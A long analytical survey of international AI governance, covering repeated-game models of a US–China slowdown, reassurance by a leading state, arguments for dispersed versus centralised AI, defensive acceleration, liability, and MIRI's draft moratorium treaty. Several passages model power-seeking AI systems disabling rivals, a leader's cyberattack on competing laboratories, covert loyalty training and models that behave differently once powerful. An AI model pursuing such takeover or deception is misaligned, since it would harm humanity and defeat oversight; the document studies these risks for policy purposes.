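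Besides bias, *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) considers the problems of deliberate deception, poor intelligence and imperfect control over one's own side. Control is especially difficult in AI because private companies do most of the work. If an American company ignored its government's slowdown, Beijing might see that as a breach by the United States. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

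Even occasional, unbiased errors add up. Suppose two governments each make one move a month and always hold back, but each has a 5% chance of misreading any given move by the other as cheating. Over a year, or 24 moves, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%.

Tit for tat handles misread moves badly. If A misreads B's move in January, A races in February, B answers in March, A answers that in April, and the feud continues until another error interrupts it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study how misperception can produce such cycles, as well as lasting traps, in a repeated security dilemma. Grim trigger, a harsher rule under which a player never cooperates again after one defection, is even worse. In the example, it would have a 91% chance of ending all cooperation within two years. In Axelrod's second computer tournament, where programs played the repeated prisoner's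 dilemma against each other, grim trigger came 52nd out of 62.

A more forgiving rule helps but has a drawback. A government could ignore one apparent violation in three, a version of what Axelrod calls generous tit for tat, or respond only after two in a row.

| Rule | Chance that a false alarm within the year leads to retaliation | What a real cheater can get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 71% | One month before the response |
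| Ignore one apparent violation in three | 56% | One violation in three |
| Respond only to two in a row | 5% | Cheating every other month, indefinitely |

Ignoring a third of violations lowers the chance of a feud only modestly, but it makes feuds short, with about three retaliations on average. Waiting for two apparent violations in a row before retaliating nearly eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent. If the errors come from the same unreliable informant or the same prejudice, a second mistake is quite likely to follow the first.

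Another remedy is contrition, in which a side that defected by accident accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. Axelrod reports that generous and contrite versions of tit for tat both did well once he and a colleague added errors to the tournament. Contrition would suit a government whose company broke the slowdown without permission. It helps less with misreadings, because a government that wrongly accuses its rival does not know it has made a mistake.

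### Making mistakes survivable

A government can be more forgiving when one missed violation would do it less harm. Mazarr wants to keep that harm small. Resilient Equilibrium, his alternative to MAIM, begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes. The two governments could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they mean to subjugate others.

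Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He therefore adds better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The centrepiece is resilience, which includes dispersing and defending AI infrastructure and preparing the rest of society to keep functioning during attacks and accidents. He also wants the United States to keep the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to strike without punishment.

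This would make a false alarm less likely to start a war. But it would require restraint in using AI against others and hardly any in developing it. If both governments invest to avoid falling behind, each may see the other's investment as an attempt to get ahead. Mazarr is fairly relaxed about this because he expects gradual progress. He accepts that leaders who believed otherwise might act rashly, and that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change the situation.

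### Warnings instead of threats

A government that has slowed down still has to persuade its rival to follow. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler proposes to do this using the distinction between threats and warnings in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat commits a government to a punishment it might later prefer not to carry out, such as a nuclear strike in defence of an ally. The other side has little reason to doubt a warning, because it describes what the government would do anyway, such as defend its own territory.

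Tacit bargaining can rely largely on warnings. "If you do not slow down, we will speed up again" is believable because few governments would want to hold back alone. MAIM has to rely on threats, since sabotage could start a war that the saboteur would rather avoid. Drexler would also warn rivals that an unrestrained race might destroy them whoever wins, but this works only on a government that believes it. If a rival understands mutual security and still rejects it, he suggests treating that rival as possibly hostile, though other governments may find it difficult to tell such a rival from one that is simply unconvinced.

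Drexler wants to redirect the competition, rather than stop it, towards defensive weapons and verification technology. He expects advanced AI to make these effective enough for both sides to be secure. He illustrates the stakes by assigning each side 95 points if they cooperate. If one side dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both try to dominate, either might win or lose everything.

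With these numbers, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because dominating a cooperative rival has a slightly higher payoff than cooperating with it. But the difference is only five points, and a larger penalty for domination would turn the game into a trust dilemma. The difference is small because Drexler expects AI to create so much abundance that conquest would add little. He concedes that his figure may leave out the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering land the nation considers sacred.

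### A prize that ends the game

Repetition restrains a player only if there is a next round. A decisive strategic advantage might abolish it.

With the same textbook payoffs and w at 0.9, holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Racing once and facing a racing rival ever after is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9), or 14, so restraint is the better choice. But if one defection brings permanent dominance worth V, restraint is at least as good as racing only when V is 30 or less. A tougher rule of retaliation would not change this, because the loser could no longer retaliate.

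The result is less bleak if the bid might fail. Let p be the chance of success, and let failure lead back to the 14 points. Restraint then pays as long as

pV + 14(1 − p) ≤ 30

Racing becomes attractive only when the prize is worth more than 46 if the chance of success is even, or more than 174 if the chance is 10%. A government that doubts it could win, or fears losing control of the system, may therefore hold back even if it would value dominance highly.

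Matching a rival's restraint can also work when dominance takes long enough to achieve that the rival has time to respond. If dominance takes a year of racing and the rival notices after two months, it has ten months left in which to punish the defection by racing too. But the rival also has to be strong enough for its return to the race to matter, and a state with a fraction of the leader's computing power may not be.

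A long record of matched concessions does not prove that a rival will keep holding back, since a state that planned to break out would have good reason to match every step until the last. Bidgood cites a related objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures that states which proved trustworthy on small issues will remain so as the stakes and the temptation rise.

### What a leader could offer

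Patell and Guest start from this hard case. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Like Mazarr's, this restraint applies to how AI is used, so the United States could pursue it while developing AI as fast as it liked.

A public promise makes aggression less attractive, because a government that breaks it loses reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, such a promise works only if this penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance, and they doubt that it would be. American voters might not punish a broken promise that had benefited them, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

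Spending money to show good faith works even less well if the government bears the cost whatever it does later. An aggressive government would pay too, since it stands to gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a war until it is dominant. A deposit that a government loses if it breaks its word is more promising. For instance, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be enormous, and a dominant America might be able to take it back by force. The parties would also have to settle who holds the deposit and what counts as a violation, which amounts to negotiating an agreement.

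The most reassuring option would be to make aggression technically impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that no secret system exists. The guarantee would also have to hold as each system helped build its successor. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would disable American assets after an American first strike. They consider both speculative, partly because each side would have an incentive to fool the sensors.

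The government could take more modest measures now. It could make sure the documents that define how AI models should behave include respect for other countries' sovereignty, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and strengthen Congress's control over military force and covert action. No single measure would be enough, but Patell and Guest think several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are close.

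How much reassurance a rival needs depends on what it believes. Suppose it is currently satisfied that Washington means no harm, but sees a probability p that Washington will turn aggressive once it is dominant. If a preventive war would cost the rival c and domination would cost it V_B, Patell and Guest's model has it refrain from war only if

p ≤ c/V_B

If domination would be 20 times as bad as war, the rival can tolerate at most a 5% risk of domination. Few governments could promise that their successors would keep the risk that low.

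But p assumes that dominance is certain. If the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can confer dominance at all, and a 50% chance that the United States is on course to achieve it, it can tolerate a 20% chance of American aggression, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 is 5%. The promise also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up. Patell and Guest consider uncertainty about dominance realistic, but AI progress could end it. If the rival became convinced that dominance was possible and that the United States was about to achieve it, it could again tolerate only a 5% chance of aggression.

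## Spreading AI power among many holders

If no country could dominate the others, rivals would need promises and threats less. Some writers therefore want to keep advanced AI in many hands, including governments, companies and people who run capable models on their own machines. They expect that none of these holders would be strong enough to overpower the rest, even if not all of them are wise or kind.

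*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, uses the American constitution as its model. Barak writes that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or geniuses. He wants no party to have a monopoly on intelligence. That includes the AI itself, because even a model with an excellent character cannot replace a democratic process. He works on AI safety and accepts that the dangers are real. But he recalls that in the McCarthy period, although there were many Soviet spies, the measures against them did harm to liberty that outweighed their benefits.

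*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, adds practical worries about central control. A single organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people, who would be good at getting to the top. It might permanently entrench the values of a few people. A single accident or theft could affect everything at once, and fewer outsiders would be testing the system for deception.

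Dispersed power might also limit the damage from mistakes. The essay's technical example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one does not gain control of the rest. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge applies a similar idea to AI development as a whole. If there are many systems of roughly equal power and the first turns out badly, developers can learn from it and build the next one differently, whereas a single dominant system would give them only one attempt. He doubts that the researchers of 2015 could have made GPT-4 behave well without seeing it or its predecessors.

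History supports the fear of concentrated power. Dictatorships caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while printing presses and mobile phones spread widely without doing intolerable harm. But no government lets its citizens own nuclear weapons. Whether AI is more like printing presses or nuclear weapons in this respect depends on how much damage one holder could do before the others stopped it.

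### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has a programme for limiting that damage. He first set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants to speed up protective technologies more than harmful ones, and to favour those that do not give a central authority more power. Examples include air filters, open-source vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

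Buterin explains the combination by removing one element at a time. If people spread AI without improving defence, they may avoid a world dictator but face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in charge for good. If they strengthen defence under central control, the centre may become the danger. He points to Covid, which may have come from government-funded research, and to the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. If they decentralise and defend but try to slow technology down, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but does not think such restraint can last forever.

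Defensive acceleration is therefore mainly a plan for surviving fast progress. Developers who follow it would be selective about what they build, but it gives them no reason to expect a rival to slow down.

### One Western project or several

The fear of concentrated power applies most directly to proposals to merge the leading Western companies into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, compares such a project with several competing ones.

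A merger would remove the race between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could have curbed that race without a merger. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal models, or even blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

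The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have more resources than any company has now and closer ties to the US government. A coup would be easier because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to one person. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because the project would have no competitor to undercut. The government could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying. Forethought considers such rules weaker than competition, because a project with enormous power could ignore them.

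Information security might improve, since a merged project would have fewer separate systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But the project would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to secure than the separate companies would have had. Forethought expects a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

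Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses that it is very unsure. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. Its conclusion depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's researchers put the chance below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept more risk of dictatorship in return for a better chance of stopping in time, provided that a merger improved that chance.

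### Competing on safety

Competition could also improve safety directly, through a "race to the top". Forethought gives three ways this might happen. Companies have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research so they look more responsible than competitors, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

Customers can judge some kinds of safety much better than others. A business will soon notice if an AI agent deletes its files, and it can switch to another provider. It can't easily tell whether a model would help a stranger design a pathogen, or would behave differently once the model had more power. Trustworthy outside tests could reveal these dangers, but a customer who reads the results may still choose the cheaper and more dangerous model, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

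Legal liability can make the company pay for that harm. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would buy it. But a company with only $5 billion to lose before bankruptcy would save just $50 million a year by buying it, so it would do better financially to take the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the damage and what the company can pay, if an insurer could cover so large a loss.

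Buterin favours liability because it is less likely than detailed rules to go out of date. He considers applying it to users, companies that offer AI as a service, and developers. Users decide what the AI does, so making them liable would encourage developers to sell tools that stay under their users' control. But many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data-centre operators a reason to secure their machines.

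Liability has limits that competition cannot remove. Buterin concedes that it would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster. It also works less well for open models, because the developer may have no control over a copy that someone else has altered. A company also cannot compensate anyone for human extinction. Companies are therefore more likely to race to the top in preventing frequent, visible failures that hurt paying customers than in preventing the rare disasters that worry people most.

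### Ten chances at alignment

Having several AI systems may also be safer than having one if developers cannot be sure that any particular system will be aligned, meaning that its values fit with humanity's. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others and becomes superintelligent, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler, whereas if a large population of AGIs survives, about 10% of them will be aligned.

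If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and the probability that all ten are is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The first figure matters if a single friendly superintelligence is enough to protect people, and the second if a single hostile one is enough to destroy them. Developers might do much better than 10%, which would change the comparison.

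| What survival requires | Each system has a 10% chance of being aligned | Each system has a 90% chance of being aligned |
|---|---|---|
| The only system is aligned | 10% | 90% |
| At least one of ten is aligned | 65% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of ten are aligned | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten are aligned | One in ten billion | 35% |

If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten systems are better than one only if one or two aligned systems are enough. The chance that at least two of the ten are aligned is 26%, but the chance of at least three is 7%, which is lower than the single system's 10%. With a 90% chance each, ten systems are better than one if the aligned majority can contain the rest, but much worse if a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe.

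Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AI systems to a single ruling one. They argue that humanity could survive if a critical mass of systems were aligned, and that even without a majority it might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. They also acknowledge that a long conflict among the systems, a danger a single ruler would not pose, might kill human bystanders even if many of the systems were benevolent.

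The figures also depend on the systems being independent, which real AI systems are unlikely to be. Companies train on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes distil each other's models, so a flaw in a common method could affect them all. If the ten systems were either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would fall from 65% to 10%, the same as for a single system. If that case and full independence were equally likely, the chance would be about 38%. Shared methods also make it more likely that all ten are aligned, so they help if one hostile system would be fatal and hurt if one friendly system would be enough for safety.

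The chances could also change over time. Millidge expects developers to improve with practice, which would raise the chances for later systems, but he also describes how competition could lower them again. A system that spends part of its resources on helping people may grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, so selection could favour the second even if most systems were aligned at the start.

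### Whether power would stay dispersed

All of this assumes that the leader cannot eliminate the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest with three lengths of time. The leader needs time A to prepare a disabling attack, the follower needs time D to prepare a defence, and the follower starts later by a lag L. The leader ends up alone if it attacks and

A < L + D

If the follower is seven months behind and needs one month to prepare its defence, the leader succeeds with any attack that takes less than eight months. If the lag is only two months, the attack must take less than three. An attack that takes less time than the lag always succeeds, no matter how quickly the follower can prepare.

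The model describes autonomous, power-seeking AI systems, but the same race against time could occur between companies or states that use AI against each other. In one example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that the lag between the leading system and the next is probably months, while attack and defence take days. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92%. If attacks instead take about 30 days, defences take three and the lag is 15, the chance is about 0.3%. Additional competitors make a single winner less likely in the model, because the lag tends to shrink and the leader has to defeat every rival. A system that is unsure whether it is in the lead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

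Millidge argues that a leader using AI to improve its own AI would gain a decisive advantage only if capability doubled in much less time than its lead over competitors. If training a successor takes three to six months, a seven-month lead allows one or two rounds of improvement. He therefore leans weakly against a sudden runaway, but notes that developers can improve the software around a model much faster than they can train a new one. He considers a cyberattack on competing laboratories the quickest way to turn an advantage in intelligence into dominance.

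The economics of AI also favour concentration. Barak accepts that more computing power produces more intelligence, so systems are getting bigger and more expensive, unlike the personal computers that replaced mainframes. He fears that concentrated power could be the default, but believes that people and legislators can choose otherwise. Forethought suggests that a government could make the leading company sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Forethought thinks such measures, if implemented well, could make the risk of a decisive strategic advantage very low.

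But a company will not strengthen its competitors voluntarily, so such rules need a government powerful enough to enforce them. The US government could enforce them on an American company, but no authority could currently make the United States or China share its models with the other.

### More holders, more ways to cause a disaster

Even if power stayed dispersed, development would not slow down, and more people and organisations could cause mass harm. If each holder of a dangerous capability had an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness, the annual risk would be about 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists this danger among the objections it considers, along with repeated takeover attempts and traps in which everyone pursues their own interest and all end up worse off.

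Defensive acceleration tries to reduce the risk each holder poses rather than the number of holders. *d/acc* illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitors detect the virus early, air filters already clean most indoor air, and cheap testers warn people when the virus is present. The outbreak dies out even though only 60% of people follow basic advice on masks and staying at home.

Partial cooperation can be enough to stop an epidemic, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three others and filters halve this to 1.5, any further cut of more than a third brings the number below one. This defense doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker or control every laboratory, and the same filters work against many pathogens, including ones that no one has yet designed.

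Computer security is harder to judge. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, citing earlier work on cyber conflict, write that attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. With enough investment, the defender may find nearly all the flaws and gain the advantage. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its owner has fixed 950, and each attacker finds one at random. A single attacker fails 95% of the time. But if a hundred attackers try independently, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.6%. To raise that chance to about 60%, the owner would have to fix 995 flaws.

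More attackers therefore require a much better defence. Sharing corrections makes that feasible, because one good correction can protect everyone who uses the program, and dispersed AI would give more defenders the means to search for flaws. The effect of dispersion on safety depends on whether those corrections arrive before the attacks. In biology, defenders may be worse off for years even if good defences exist, because engineers have to install filters building by building, while anyone can copy a model in hours. For persuasion, there may be no equivalent of a software patch.

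Millidge argues that if defence keeps the advantage, the aligned majority could contain a rogue AI, much as societies contain criminals. If attack has a large advantage, one rogue system might take over, and each additional holder increases the chance of that. Spreading AI power can then make it easier for a small group to devastate the world, even though it also makes it harder for any government to dominate it.

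The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for the defences to be ready. He would start with liability. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the signatures would work for all such chips or none, so that no government could exempt its military.

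The pause is a form of top-down coordination, although Buterin would keep it in reserve and exempt consumer devices. He found no way to gain time through dispersion alone. He regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

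## Binding international agreements on AI development

Buterin's emergency pause assumes that governments have already agreed who can order it and have required chipmakers to build chips that can be made to comply. Supporters of top-down coordination want to settle these questions in advance, in a binding agreement. They expect the agreement to create common knowledge of the rule (each party knows it, and knows that the others know it), give inspectors a right of entry, cover countries other than the leading rivals, and survive a change of leaders.

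Common knowledge matters most in a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives an example in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. Suppose a government expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the government is better off racing too, because building superintelligence first lowers the risk and leaves the government in charge if humanity survives. But if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

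Whether the government should then hold back depends on how bad it considers a world led by its rival. Suppose it scores extinction as 0, a world it leads as 1, a world its rival leads as v, and the world after mutual restraint as (1 + v)/2, halfway between the last two. Racing against a restrained rival is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is higher if v exceeds about 0.11. On these numbers, a government would race alone only if it thought its rival's rule nearly as bad as extinction.

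Such a government can learn what to expect more clearly from a signed text with agreed definitions than from a concession it might misread. A signed text does not help with a leader who dismisses the danger. Carlsmith points out that such a leader might race whatever others did, and might not want a general slowdown either.

Rivals can already spy on each other, but foreign inspectors need the host country's consent to enter a data centre, check its chips against a register and monitor what those chips are running.

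If only the leading countries pause, others can catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause on other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The claim about durability is weaker. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties and has been in force since 1970, outlasting many governments. But North Korea withdrew in 2003, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) treats the limited consequences as a sign of how fragile voluntary regimes are. A treaty deters new leaders somewhat, because they would have to break with it publicly, but it cannot stop one who is determined to leave.

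Rivalry can supply part of this, since two governments that keep matching each other's moves develop fairly firm expectations and can threaten third countries with sabotage. But rivalry alone doesn't give either side a right to inspect the other, or an agreed way to decide when it is safe to resume development.

### Four designs

A 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), found seven models for an international AI institution. Some of these would only build scientific consensus or coordinate policy. Most proposals to restrain development or use follow one of four designs.

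| Design | What it forbids | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a dangerous use | One named use, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Usually each state, with its own intelligence | Each state, by protest or retaliation |
| Licensing and inspection | Large training runs without approval or adequate security | National regulators, audited by an international agency | National regulators, and states that can withhold chips |
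| Moratorium | Training above a fixed limit, and research that would get round the limit | An international technical body and the leading states' intelligence services | The parties, through sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption |
| Single international project | Frontier training outside the project | The project's members | The members, through their control of chips |

A ban on one use of a technology is the easiest kind of agreement to negotiate, because nobody has to give up the technology itself. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons, for example, forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people. Scher and colleagues note that its wording does not cover testing such a weapon or making one by accident. A similar ban in AI would do little about loss of control, which could happen before anyone put the system to use.

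The usual model for licensing is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and also promotes nuclear energy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national rules. Companies would have to notify their government before any training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and would later need approval. An International AI Agency would then align the national rules, audit compliance and share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation.

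This would be powerful leverage, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting states control. But the agency he proposes would promote frontier development while making it safer, so it would restrain careless developers much more than fast ones. One of the national regimes he counted on, an American executive order, lasted only until January 2025.

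Critics of the nuclear model object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or count. Belfield answers that training it takes enormous amounts of visible equipment and electricity. This answers the objection well for rules about the size of training runs, but less well for rules about what models can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them, but that the same is not true of someone judging an AI system's capabilities.

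A moratorium avoids that judgement by stopping all training above a certain size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" and calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties its strongest precedents, because they combine legal duties with technical inspection. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this proposal, Belfield's and others like them rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips.

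Belfield also explores a joint project led by the United States that would include its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. A project that included China from the start could end the race between China and the United States, but only if the two governments shared their most valuable technology.

### MIRI's draft, from threshold to breach

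Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty for a moratorium, with commentary. They believe that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They call their numbers best guesses.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
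| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation, and training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

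To enforce the limits, the parties have to know where the chips are. The draft allows no group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to find all its clusters above this threshold, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

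Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which makes secret training of a large new model impractical. However, the same cluster could pass the 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model in about 73 days, and no inspector would be monitoring it because clusters of that size are permitted without being declared. The draft's commentary accepts that the chip limit might have to fall to eight, which would double the time.

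Better training methods would gradually make any limit on computation useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could produce the equivalent of a model that would originally have taken 10^24 operations to train, and do so in under three months. The draft therefore also bans research into better AI chips, more efficient training of general-purpose AI, and training spread across many small sites. Each state would punish violations at home, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

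An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. Its technical body would set the detailed rules, which either country could veto. A party with credible evidence of a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

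The council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap, because these are the two countries that matter most. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* describes a similar weakness in the nuclear regime, where countries with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. The draft partly makes up for the gap, because the two countries would keep up their own intelligence work, receive everything the technical body learns, and promise not to hide from each other's satellites and other sensors. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious.

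A party that discovered an illegal training run would have to report and halt it. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so other countries would not need to prove intent. The parties would first use a procedure for settling disputes, to avoid unnecessary "protective actions". Pressure would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. This last step resembles the sabotage in MAIM, except that the parties would have agreed on the rule beforehand. Concentrating chips in known places would make them easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage.

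Countries that did not sign could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could rent computing power inside the treaty area, under monitoring, unless the parties withdrew that access too. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face the same escalating pressure, and every signatory would have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against them. The agreement would coerce these countries, since they would not have accepted the rule.

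The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. They also plan for a party that leaves early. The council could cap chip production to prevent stockpiling, and even signatories would need the council's unanimous consent to buy chipmaking equipment, in case one of them built a chip industry and then withdrew.

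### Slow talks and weak terms

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds two common criticisms of proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. One is that the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its rules, and the other is that AI moves faster than institutions. The START nuclear treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent talks. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a training run at MIRI's upper limit would become 27 times as effective over even three years of talks.

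Governments may also agree only on what the least willing of them will accept. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield finds this encouraging because the safeguards later became extensive, but he expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build.

Scher and colleagues try to save time by having a text ready before leaders want one, starting with transparency measures, and keeping the council small. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, but keeping them tighter for longer would require the council's approval. A council of two could decide quickly, but the limits would be only as strict as the less worried government allowed. Starting late would also make the treaty more intrusive. The draft mainly restricts training, because Scher and colleagues assume that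 the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence. Once existing models can do much of the research, inspectors also have to control how people run them.

### Cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, that a treaty would restrain only the law-abiding side. They say American authorities would enforce it at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. They cite China's record of taking the benefits of trade agreements and evading the obligations as evidence of its intentions.

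They also consider verification almost impossible, in a section that they say an AI model largely wrote. The same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. This is a strong objection to banning particular uses, but a much weaker one to MIRI's draft, under which inspectors would count chips and limit training regardless of how people later used the models.

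Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time either. Yet they would deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and they cite estimates that such chokepoints could last five to ten years. If American officials can track hardware well enough to keep it from China, the same tracking would support a treaty. Both policies would be weaker if smugglers evade that tracking, as the paper's own examples suggest they often do. A treaty would have to deal with chips already in China, but denial gives China no reason to hold back. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also leaves the risk of losing control of American systems, because they want the United States to go as fast as possible.

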